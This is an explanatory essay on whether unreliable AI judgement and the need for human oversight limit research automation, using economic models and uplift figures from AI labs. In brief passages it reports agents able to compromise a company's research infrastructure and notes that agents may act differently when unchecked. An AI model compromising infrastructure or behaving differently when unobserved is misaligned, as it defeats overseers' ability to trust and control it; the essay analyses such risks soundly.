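# Do unreliable judgement and the need for oversight limit the automation of research by AI?

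## The claim and the terms it uses

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that scientists and engineers used to do themselves, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. At the companies that build the largest AI models, researchers already hand much of their work to agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. By then, its agents could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

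People at the company nevertheless set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also step in along the way: over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is in a similar position. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and human researchers remain in control of the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

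Agents can do days of work, but people still choose the work and check it. One explanation is that these remaining human steps, rather than what AI can do at its best, now limit how fast research is automated. This claim has two forms.

### Poor judgement and missing trust

Research judgement means deciding which questions to pursue, which results to believe and when to stop. An agent that is bad at this can spend a week writing flawless code for a pointless experiment, or mistake a bug for a discovery and build on it. If AI judgement is too unreliable to leave unsupervised, people have to keep checking the work, because they cannot tell beforehand when it will go wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes similar problems in OpenAI's November 2026 assessment of its own agents. The agents still struggled with research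 judgement and experiment planning, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

The other form of the claim is that the need for oversight would limit automation even if the agents' work were good. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its users and developers intend, even when nobody checks. A company that cannot yet establish this for its agents needs people to check their work, and few people are qualified to do this. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had been capable enough to compromise its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training.

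Oversight is the human work of directing, checking, approving and, where needed, stopping what AI systems do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that an overseer has to understand the process. Someone who approves code they cannot follow is not exercising informed control. The paper calls the amount of oversight a research process needs "oversight demand", and the difference between that amount and what people achieve the "oversight gap". Speed alone can widen the gap. If an agent hands in twenty results a day and each takes half an hour to check, checking takes ten hours, which is more than one reviewer's working day. If the agent works twice as fast, checking takes twenty hours. The paper also lists effects that can narrow the gap: agents leave detailed logs, and they take over routine tasks, which frees researchers to review if they choose to spend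 the time that way.

Better judgement would make an AI agent reliable, but it would not necessarily give people reason to trust it. Suppose people check 100 of the agent's results and find that 99 are good. This is strong evidence about its unchecked results only if the agent behaves the same when nobody is checking, which is uncertain if the agent may be misaligned.

### Rival explanations

Automation could also be slow for reasons that have little to do with judgement or trust. The simplest is a shortage of computing power. Training a large model occupies a great many chips for a long time, whoever decided to train it, and an agent with perfect judgement and everybody's confidence would still have to wait for the result. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" for progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. (A bottleneck is the step or input whose slowness holds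 back the whole process.)

Good judgement is more valuable when chips are scarce, because a badly chosen experiment displaces a better one. Better choices would get more progress out of the same chips. Researchers queueing for a cluster may therefore also be limited by poor judgement. To estimate how much, we can ask how much faster research would go if judgement improved and the cluster stayed the same size.

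Missing capability is harder to separate from unreliable judgement. Choosing good experiments is a skill, so it seems natural to say that an agent that chooses badly lacks a capability. But then the claim that "judgement, not capability, sets the pace" is confused. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about the obstacles to automating their work. They named reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty. Several of these could count as either judgement or capability.

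Capability here means the best an AI system can do on a task, even if it doesn't do it every time. Reliability is how often the system gives an acceptable result on a given kind of task, and how predictable its failures are. Loosely, it is the performance people can count on without checking.

An agent that solves some kind of task half the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting at least one right answer in five independent tries. The real chance is lower, since an agent will often repeat its own mistakes. The agent is clearly capable of the task, but that is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. If the task is to write a program and good tests exist, a computer can do this, and the main drawback of low reliability is the extra computing. No such test exists for a proposed research direction, so picking the good proposal out of five takes the same judgement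 that the agent could not reliably supply.

Poor judgement can therefore reflect a lack of either capability or reliability. If an agent never proposes a worthwhile experiment, however often it is asked, it lacks a capability, and the rival explanation is correct. If it mixes good proposals with bad ones that look just as good, it is capable but unreliable, and a person has to sort them. Telling these cases apart takes repeated trials and expert judges, because a single failure could occur in either case.

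### One project in six phases

Research projects involve judgement and review at more than one point. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a taxonomy by the research group Epoch AI, makes it easier to see where. It is named after O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The taxonomy divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' activity by the same phases.

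A team might suspect that its training data contains too many near-copies of the same documents, and that removing them would make the next model better at mathematics. In the *decide* phase, the team chooses whether this hunch deserves people and chips more than its other hunches do, which is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Owen's interviewees put such high-level planning among the hardest things to automate. It takes relatively little of their time, but a project's productivity depends on it. It also made up only a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in the first eight months of 2026.

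To *design* the experiment, somebody turns the hunch into a test by deciding how alike two documents must be to count as copies, how large a model to train, and what improvement would count as success. Removing copies also makes the dataset smaller, so a fair comparison needs a second dataset with the same amount of text removed at random. An agent might not think of this, but a colleague who reads the plan before the experiment runs could notice the omission.

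*Build* means writing the filter and producing the two datasets. Owen's interviewees expected this kind of implementation work to be automated first. Debugging in particular seemed to them easier to verify, which makes reliability less important. A crash is obvious, but if the filter runs without an error and deletes all the worked solutions along with the copies, a reviewer has to look for the mistake to find it.

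In the *run* phase, the team trains the models and watches for trouble. Much of the watching is routine, but if the error suddenly jumps partway through, someone must decide whether to stop, restart from an earlier point or wait, while expensive chips keep running. Large runs may also need a person's approval before they start.

Suppose the filtered model then scores two points higher in mathematics. To *analyse* that result, the team asks whether the filter caused it, or whether it came from chance or from test questions that slipped into the training data. This takes judgement about what to believe, which the interviewees also thought hard to automate because it requires deep reasoning in new situations and high reliability. Finally, the team has to *communicate* the finding by writing it up for colleagues, who will decide whether to use the filter in the company's next big model. If the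 write-up claims more than the data support and no reader notices, colleagues will base that decision on the error, and the next round of research will start from a false premise.

A coding error in the build phase may show up within minutes, but a poor choice of question in the decide phase may not show up for months, if ever, because nobody sees the results of the experiments the team did not run. An agent or a person therefore gets far less practice with feedback in deciding than in building.

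Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. The ratings are the group's subjective estimates, but the top of the scale is useful for examining both forms of the claim. A task can stay at 4 either because the AI's work is sometimes wrong or because nobody is yet willing to use its output without approval.

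### Uplift, acceleration and time horizon

People who report that AI makes research "three times faster" may mean any of three quantities. *Coding uplift* is how many times more code of equal quality a person produces per hour with AI than without. *Researcher uplift* is how many times more valuable research output a person produces with AI than without. *Research acceleration* is how many times faster a whole organisation or field advances because of AI, taking into account computing power and all other inputs.

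An example from Kwa (2026), a note by a researcher at METR, shows how much researcher uplift and research acceleration can differ. A researcher used to spend half her time coding. With AI she produces eight times as much code per hour, but her other work goes no faster. On a standard economic model, in which extra code can partly make up for thinking time that has not increased, her researcher uplift is the square root of eight, about 2.8. If every researcher in the company gets the same help but the number of chips stays the same, they all want to run more experiments on the same cluster. Kwa calculates a research acceleration of about 1.8 in this case, using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much labour and compute each contribute.

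| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | about 2.8 |
| Research acceleration | about 1.8 |

Figures that seem to conflict may both be true because they measure different things. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, with the gains "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa thinks researcher uplift at the company was probably more than twofold by the second quarter of that year.

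The words "of equal quality" and "valuable" in the definitions matter as well. The eight in the example comes from Anthropic's count of the code its engineers merge each day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Measuring speed can also overstate the gain in value. A researcher may use AI to make a chart of her project's task list in an hour instead of two days, but gain little value because she would never have made the chart without AI. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of AI use, defining value by what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

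Unlike uplift, which describes people working with AI, the *time horizon* describes an AI system working on its own. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced the 50% version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after timing people with relevant expertise on the tasks. A five-hour horizon refers to five hours of human work, and the model may finish or fail a task of that length in ten minutes.

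The choice of success rate can greatly change the measured horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in late 2025 METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Later models have far exceeded both figures. But the 50% horizon is still closer to a measure of capability than of reliability, and even at 80% one task in five fails, with no indication of which. Work that needs no checking would require a much higher success rate, and therefore shorter tasks.

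A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Epoch AI objects that METR's benchmark leaves out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. The difference may be large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside Google and OpenAI at minutes, whereas projections from benchmarks put it at hours.

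## How one slow step limits a whole research process

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 24 (60%) on coding, running experiments and other work that AI can speed up, and 16 (40%) on judgement and review. If AI makes the first kind of work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the second, her output will rise by less than ten times. Economic models differ on how much less, and on whether even faster AI would raise it further.

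### A fixed recipe

The simplest model treats research as a recipe. Every project needs the two kinds of work in the ratio 60 to 40, and more of one is useless without more of the other. A week's worth of research used to take 24 + 16 = 40 hours. It now takes 2.4 + 16 = 18.4 hours, so the researcher completes 40/18.4, or about 2.2, weeks' worth of research each week. In shares of her time, the gain is

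1/(0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

Even if AI did its part instantly, the 16 hours of judgement and review would remain, so the whole process can never become more than 40/16 = 2.5 times as fast. Speeding up AI's part tenfold has already brought her most of the way to that limit. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a program that cannot run faster limits the speed of the whole.

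A slow step limits research less if faster work can replace some of the work in that step. When each test took days, a researcher with four ideas had to think hard before choosing one. If a test now takes an hour, she can try all four. She still has to judge the results, but she needs less foresight.

### When cheap work can replace scarce work

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. At σ = 0 there is no substitution at all, which is the fixed recipe. Let β be the share of time that the accelerated work took before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds it up. If the researcher always divides her hours in the best way, her uplift is

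U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Kwa uses this formula for coding, and Cunningham (2026) derives it in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*. In the derivation, output is a kind of average of the two sorts of work, and the lower σ is, the more the scarcer sort lowers that average. Cunningham finds the division of time at which an extra hour of either sort would add the same amount to output, then substitutes that division into the average to get the formula.

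With σ = 0.5, the example gives (0.6/√10 + 0.4)^(−2), or about 2.9, and the ceiling is 0.4^(−2) = 6.25. Both figures are higher than in the fixed recipe because the researcher can now change the mix of work. She spends about 13 hours a week on the accelerated work instead of 24, and 27 hours on judgement and review instead of 16. She then produces 5.4 times as much code and experimental work as before, and does 1.7 times as much judgement and review.

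If she kept to her old timetable, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be only 2.2, with a ceiling of 2.5. The higher figures therefore depend on her 27th hour of judgement in a week being worth as much as her 16th. This may be roughly true for reading code, but it is doubtful for having good ideas, and to that extent 6.25 is too high.

As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas model, U = g^β. The uplift in the example is then 10^0.6, or about 4.0, and it has no upper limit as the speed-up grows. A thousandfold speed-up of the same work would give an uplift of 63. The researcher divides her time as she did before, because the extra code is exactly useful enough to justify spending the same hours on it.

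The last two columns of the table each add one further improvement to the tenfold speed-up. One doubles the speed of the accelerated work, and the other doubles the speed of judgement and review.

| σ | Uplift at g = 10 | Ceiling | Extra gain if accelerated work doubles in speed | Extra gain if judgement and review double in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.25 | 22% | 56% |
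| 1 | 4.0 | none | 52% | 32% |
| 2 | 6.4 | none | 94% | 6% |

Judgement and review set the pace only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them and execution, is below 1. The two kinds of work are then complements, and speeding up execution brings smaller and smaller gains. If σ is 1 or above, a company could keep gaining by making its agents faster, even if its reviewers stayed slow.

When σ is below 1, the ceiling is (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)), which is very sensitive to σ. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Over that range, the ceiling in the example rises from about 6 to about 16, while the uplift at a tenfold speed-up rises only from 2.9 to 3.2. Those values of σ come largely from studies of how capital replaces labour across the economy, so they are weak evidence about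 how experiments replace judgement. Kwa instead infers σ from changes in code output.

### The share left to people

The ceiling also depends on 1−β, the share of the work that AI does not do. If AI took over half of the researcher's judgement and review, cutting people's share of the work from 40% to 20%, the ceiling would double to 5 under the fixed recipe. At σ = 0.5, it would quadruple to 25.

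*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds a framework around this point. A laboratory with a fixed budget buys machines and hires people, and each research task goes to whichever does it more cheaply. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones represents bottleneck strength by θ, where σ = 1/(1−θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5. The gain follows the formula above, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

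Jones assumes that a third of research spending goes to machines, materials and other non-labour inputs. If all of these became infinitely productive, progress at σ = 0.5 would be (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which software cannot replace. If AI accounts for only half of it, infinitely productive AI would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

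Letting AI take over human tasks changes the result far more. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of these tasks raises the maximum acceleration to fourfold, and automating 90% raises it to 225-fold. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to do at least about half of the human tasks, however productive the machines are. Automating more than that greatly reduces the productivity needed. At about half, machines would need to be infinitely more productive than today's, but at 60% a hundredfold improvement is enough, and at 80% a tenfold improvement is.

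Some evidence supports the choice of θ = −1. Jones cites earlier work with Ahmadpoor that estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. However, that study measured what happens when the people on a team differ, and a machine may not combine with people as another person does. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence against σ well above 1, but it is too rough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.8.

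Jones chooses the share of tasks left to people and asks what would happen at different values, while Tadepalli lets that share shrink as AI improves. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks automated, the most research that unlimited AI labour could produce is L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). This is the same ceiling as before, but it now rises with α, and it can rise without limit even if a few tasks always stay with people.

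For AI progress to keep accelerating with the same people and chips, AI must take over more tasks, because those left to humans limit the overall pace. It must also get more work out of each chip, because a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more tasks as AI takes them over. Tadepalli estimates both rates from recent trends. The share of tasks done by humans shrinks fast enough in 85% of the simulations, but chip efficiency rises fast enough in only 56%.

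That seems to count against the claim about judgement, but Tadepalli's estimate of the human share almost guarantees that result by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task that is longer. Choosing between two experiments may take a person ten minutes, so the calculation treats that choice as automated long ago, along with much of the high-level planning that Owen's interviewees thought so hard to automate.

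### When a weak step spoils the rest

All these models measure only the amount of work. But an hour of bad judgement is worse than half an hour of good judgement, because bad judgement can make the rest of a project worthless.

The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the qualities of the steps multiply. Suppose each of a project's six phases, from deciding to communicating, goes right 90% of the time, and the project is worthless if any phase goes wrong. Then 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of projects succeed. If AI makes five phases flawless but the team picks a worthwhile question only half the time, 50% of projects succeed, slightly fewer than before.

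Better automation also makes the remaining human step more valuable. Suppose the team learns to pick a good question 90% of the time instead of 50%. If the other five phases each go right 90% of the time, this adds about 24 successes per hundred projects. If the other five are flawless, it adds 40. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the economist David Autor's general argument that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

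In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to Kremer's theory. The worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each task rises with the hours spent on it. If a machine takes over one task at some fixed quality, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Imas sets out the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* and calls this the "focus effect".

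If a researcher's week consists of ten four-hour tasks and AI takes over six of them at the quality she used to achieve, she has ten hours for each of the other four. In the model, the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it, and total output is the product of the task qualities. She therefore does each of her four tasks 2.5 times as well, and total output rises by a factor of 2.5⁴, or about 39. Output would still be no lower than before if AI did its six tasks only about 54% as well as she did.

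The next table shows what happens as AI takes over more of the ten tasks. The last column assumes that automating a task uses up four times the researcher's original output, an illustrative figure.

| Tasks automated | Output (originally 1) | Output after paying for automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 39.1 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 37.0 | 9.0 |

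At this price, automating one or two tasks loses money, but automating six together is profitable because each automated task makes the next more worthwhile to automate. Automating the seventh lowers output because the researcher, who has ten hours to spend on it, does it far better than the machine would. AI may therefore improve smoothly for years while a laboratory changes little, until the laboratory automates half its workflow at once.

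Labour income can rise for the same reason. The process produces nothing without the researcher's four tasks, and each improvement in them multiplies the value of everything the machines do. Imas adds that higher wages need not mean more jobs. If each worker produces ten times as much and customers want no more than before, the firm needs fewer workers.

A 39-fold gain is implausible. A referee who spends ten hours on a paper instead of four will probably find more errors, but not 2.5 times as many, and more time won't help once the referee has found them all. The gains from focusing on the remaining work therefore shrink as that work approaches the best a person can do.

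The same assumption determines whether a weak step caps the output of the whole process. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also multiply, treating scientific productivity as the product of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. In their model, a tenfold improvement in design makes science ten times as productive, even if the questions get no better. A weak stage lowers total productivity, but caps it only if the other stages reach a point beyond which they cannot improve. Agrawal and colleagues also treat human judgement as indispensable in some stages, but this is a working assumption for the next ten years or so, and their model provides no independent evidence that judgement will remain with people.

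### Several steps, one check

Gans and Goldfarb's tasks have no particular order. In real work one step feeds the next, which affects how much checking people have to do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also pass its result unchecked to the next AI step. A run of such steps is a chain, and a person checks only the final result.

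In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in sequence, the data scientist checks only the draft report instead of the result of each step. However, the whole sequence fails if any step fails.

Suppose an agent carries out three steps, each check takes 30 minutes, and the agent redoes the work whenever a check finds a bad result. Chaining the steps and checking only the final result saves checking time if the agent gets each step right more than about 58% of the time. At 90% per step, the whole chain comes out right 73% of the time, so checking only the end takes about 41 minutes on average, including repeats, compared with 100 minutes for checking each step separately. At 50% per step, the chain succeeds once in eight tries, so checking the end takes 240 minutes, compared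 with 180 for separate checks.

A small gain in reliability near that threshold can therefore change how a whole team works, even though a larger gain elsewhere changes nothing. Chaining can also make it worthwhile to give AI steps that a person does better. If the data scientist is slightly better than AI at fetching data, leaving that step to AI may still be worthwhile, because doing it by hand would add an interruption.

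Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas by combining lists of job tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's models. They found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other. AI carries out fewer of the steps suited to it in occupations where those steps are scattered through the workflow, and it is more likely to carry out a given kind of step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. These results fit the theory but are a fairly weak test of it, because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

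For research, the model's weak point is its single check at the end, which catches a bad step only if that step visibly affects the final result. A data filter that silently deletes the wrong documents may not. When the final result doesn't reveal such errors, people have to check the intermediate steps, and much of the saving from checking only at the end is lost.

Each firm in the chaining model follows a fixed recipe, but because firms use AI in different ways, together they behave as if σ were above zero. Similarly, a research field can have more room for substitution than any one project in it, because work can move to projects that need less human attention.

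Where people do check at every stage, each stage reduces the gain further. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models software as a series of layers, each of which combines the previous layer's output with human effort, and estimates a σ of only 0.25. Suppose, for simplicity, that every layer follows the fixed recipe of the running example, with 40% of the work left to people. A tenfold gain in the first input then shrinks to 2.2-fold after one layer, 1.5-fold after two and 1.2-fold after three.

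### When the work itself changes

Most of these calculations start from a list of what people did before AI. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift and shows why such a list can mislead. In the example, with σ = 0.5, the researcher now does her old week's work 2.2 times as fast. Her new week's work contains far more code and experiments and would have taken her 156 hours without AI, so she is 3.9 times as fast when measured on that work. The value of what she produces rises by a factor of 2.9, between the other two measures.

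METR shows that value always lies between the other two measures if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. In practice, people often misjudge how much AI helps, and the order of the measures can even reverse. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that may add little value.

A constant σ is also hard to defend when the speed-up is very large. Cunningham gives the example of an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spend almost nothing on gold today, so current spending suggests that the gain would be tiny. But the gain could be enormous if people made many more things from gold once it was cheap. Gold would replace steel at a low enough price but not at today's price, so no single σ describes both situations. Similarly, how researchers work at a tenfold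 speed-up may be a poor guide to how they would work at a thousandfold one.

Automation also moves tasks from one job to another. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models where the boundaries between jobs fall. If people split the work, the next person has to reconstruct what the last one did, but if one expert does all of it, some of their expensive hours go to easy tasks. Automation shifts that balance, so a forecast that keeps today's job descriptions will miss the change in who does what.

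In *Workflows and Automation*, tasks stay together because doing one makes a person better at the others. A scientist who never works with the data may become worse at judging results, so she keeps doing some work that an agent could do. Output therefore rises little when AI becomes able to do the first few tasks in such a group, and much more when it becomes able to do the last few, because she then has no skill to maintain. If judgement depends on practice in this way, the human share of the work will fall more slowly than a list of AI's abilities suggests.

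People can also invent ways to do without a slow step. A team might replace a reviewer with an automatic test, or choose questions whose answers are easy to verify. The formulas can show how much such an invention would help, but none of them can predict it.

### Chips as the slow step

This mathematics applies whether or not the slow step is human. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks in AI research besides human labour: data and the computing power needed to run experiments, run AI agents and train models. Computing power for experiments is the main alternative to judgement as the bottleneck.

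*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out this argument for AI research, which combines thinking with experiments that need chips. Suppose AI could perfectly replace human researchers, so that a company could run any number of AI researchers. If thinking and chips are complements, the extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments. If they are substitutes, the researchers could design and choose experiments better, and so need fewer or smaller ones.

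Here σ measures how well thinking can replace chips, whereas in the earlier examples it measured how well code and experiments can replace judgement. Both limits can slow a company at once. Suppose every researcher has an uplift of 2.9, the number of chips stays the same, and labour and chips have weights of 55% and 45%, as in Greenblatt's estimate. With σ = 1 between thinking and chips, the company advances about 1.8 times as fast as before, as in Kwa's calculation. With σ = 0.5 it advances 1.6 times as fast, and can never exceed 2.2 times its earlier speed, however good its researchers become. With σ = 0 it does not speed up at all.

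Whitfill and Wu work out when AI research would speed itself up explosively with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, this happens when returns to research are high enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it happens only if each advance makes the next so much easier that progress would be explosive even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

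They then estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. On this reasoning σ is about 2.6, and computing power is not much of a bottleneck.

But the largest models also grew over the same period, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ falls to −0.1. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make chips a complete bottleneck.

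The data are not enough to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

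There is no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour in AI research, so some people use one from another field. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which cites an elasticity of about 0.7 between capital and labour in American manufacturing. If that figure applied to AI research, chips would be a bottleneck, but the two fields are not very similar.

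The value of σ between AI labour and chips may depend on judgement. Whitfill and Wu's examples of how thinking could replace chips are better ideas, more careful design and a better choice of experiments. If a company's agents are poor at these things, σ will be low partly for that reason.

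## What uplift figures would show if judgement were the limit

If judgement and review limit research, coding uplift should be far greater than researcher uplift, which should in turn be greater than the acceleration of the company's research. People would spend less of their time producing work and more of it choosing what to do and checking results. Overall gains would level off even as AI kept scoring higher on individual tasks, and the gains would be largest where results are easy to check. Each of these signs can also have other causes.

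### The signs and their other causes

A gap between coding uplift and researcher uplift is weak evidence by itself that judgement is the limit, because it appears whenever AI speeds up coding more than the rest of the job. Even in the Cobb-Douglas model (σ = 1), where uplift has no ceiling, speeding up 60% of a researcher's work tenfold gives an uplift of only 4.0. How the gap grows is more informative. If the speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, the researcher's uplift roughly quadruples at σ = 1, from 4.0 to 15.8, but at σ = 0.5 it rises only from 2.9 to 4.7. Detecting this difference requires measuring the same people at different times. Even then, the slow part of the job could be meetings rather than judgement.

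Researcher uplift can exceed research acceleration just because the company has too few chips, so it helps to know what experiments are waiting for. If chips sit idle while proposals await a decision, people are the bottleneck. If approved experiments are waiting for chips, computing power is the bottleneck, although better judgement might have ruled out some of those experiments.

Changes in how people spend their time are better evidence, because their direction depends on σ. If σ is below 1, researchers spend less of their time on the work that AI has made faster. If it is 1, they divide their time as before, and if it is above 1, they spend more of it on the faster work. Anthropic reports that its engineers now direct and review code rather than type it, and that human review has become a new bottleneck. That fits a σ below 1, but it does not show why people are checking. If reviewers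 often find serious mistakes, the agents are unreliable. If they approve nearly everything, review mostly serves to assure the company that the code is sound, which better fits the claim that the need for oversight limits automation.

A levelling-off of overall gains would be more striking, but it could also come from scarce chips, ideas getting harder to find, or tests that no longer resemble the work. Judgement could also be a limit even if gains don't level off, since AI may be taking over some of the judgement in the meantime. Gains at Anthropic had not levelled off by October 2026, when benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. But benchmarks consist largely of tasks with checkable answers, where a judgement limit would show up last.

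One of Anthropic's tests shows how large the gains on such tasks can be. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training.

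Such gains may arise because the work is easy to check, but they may also come from training. Developers can train a model most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, so agents may be more capable at them. Experts could test this by grading agents' work on tasks that are hard to check. If the work is as good there but people use less of it, the effort of checking is holding them back. If the work is worse, the agents' ability is the limit.

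### Eight times as much code

The most discussed uplift figure is Anthropic's count of merged code, which is code added to the company's shared codebase. The average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The average includes everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the median contributor's increase may be different. In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out how much additional research the increase corresponds to.

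The increase in a researcher's code output depends on her coding uplift and on any change in the time she spends coding. If she writes code sixteen times as fast but spends half as long on it, she produces eight times as much. Kwa therefore needs a formula that relates the increase in code, M, to the coding uplift, g, and the researcher uplift, U.

If she divides her time in the best way, coding takes up a share βg^(σ−1) / [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)] of it, where β is the share it took before AI. The denominator equals U^(σ−1), from the uplift formula. Dividing the new share by β gives the change in coding hours, and multiplying that by g gives the change in code:

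M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa sets β to one half, assumes that AI speeds up only coding, and finds the coding uplift that would produce M = 8 at each value of σ. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a further doubling of coding speed.

| σ | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Extra gain if coding speed doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2% |
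| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 23% |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 41% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 83% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 96% |

At σ = 1 the researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, and it barely changes in the other rows. When coding and other work are strong complements, people shift many hours from coding to other work, so eight times as much code implies an enormous coding uplift. When the two are good substitutes, people spend more time coding, and a much smaller coding uplift is enough to produce that much code.

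These effects cancel so closely partly by chance. Near σ = 1, the result's sensitivity to σ is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is about 7.4. If code output had risen thirtyfold instead of eightfold, the sensitivity would be nearly thirty times as great.

The result depends much more on β. Kwa set it to one half because that was roughly the median of the values people found reasonable when asked. At σ = 1, the uplift would be 4.3 for researchers who used to spend 70% of their time coding and exactly 2 for those who spent a third of their time coding.

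In the table, the researcher's uplift so far is about 2.8 at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, so that figure is little help in deciding whether a limit lies ahead. At σ = 0.5 her uplift can never exceed 4, and doubling her coding speed again would add only 11%. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the same doubling would add 41%.

Kwa narrows down σ by considering how people spend their time. If coding is less than 23 times as fast as before, and contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, σ must be at least 0.5. Kwa thinks both assumptions are reasonable, but neither is based on measurement. Anthropic could improve on them by recording how its researchers spend their time.

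### Does the code figure rule out a strict limit?

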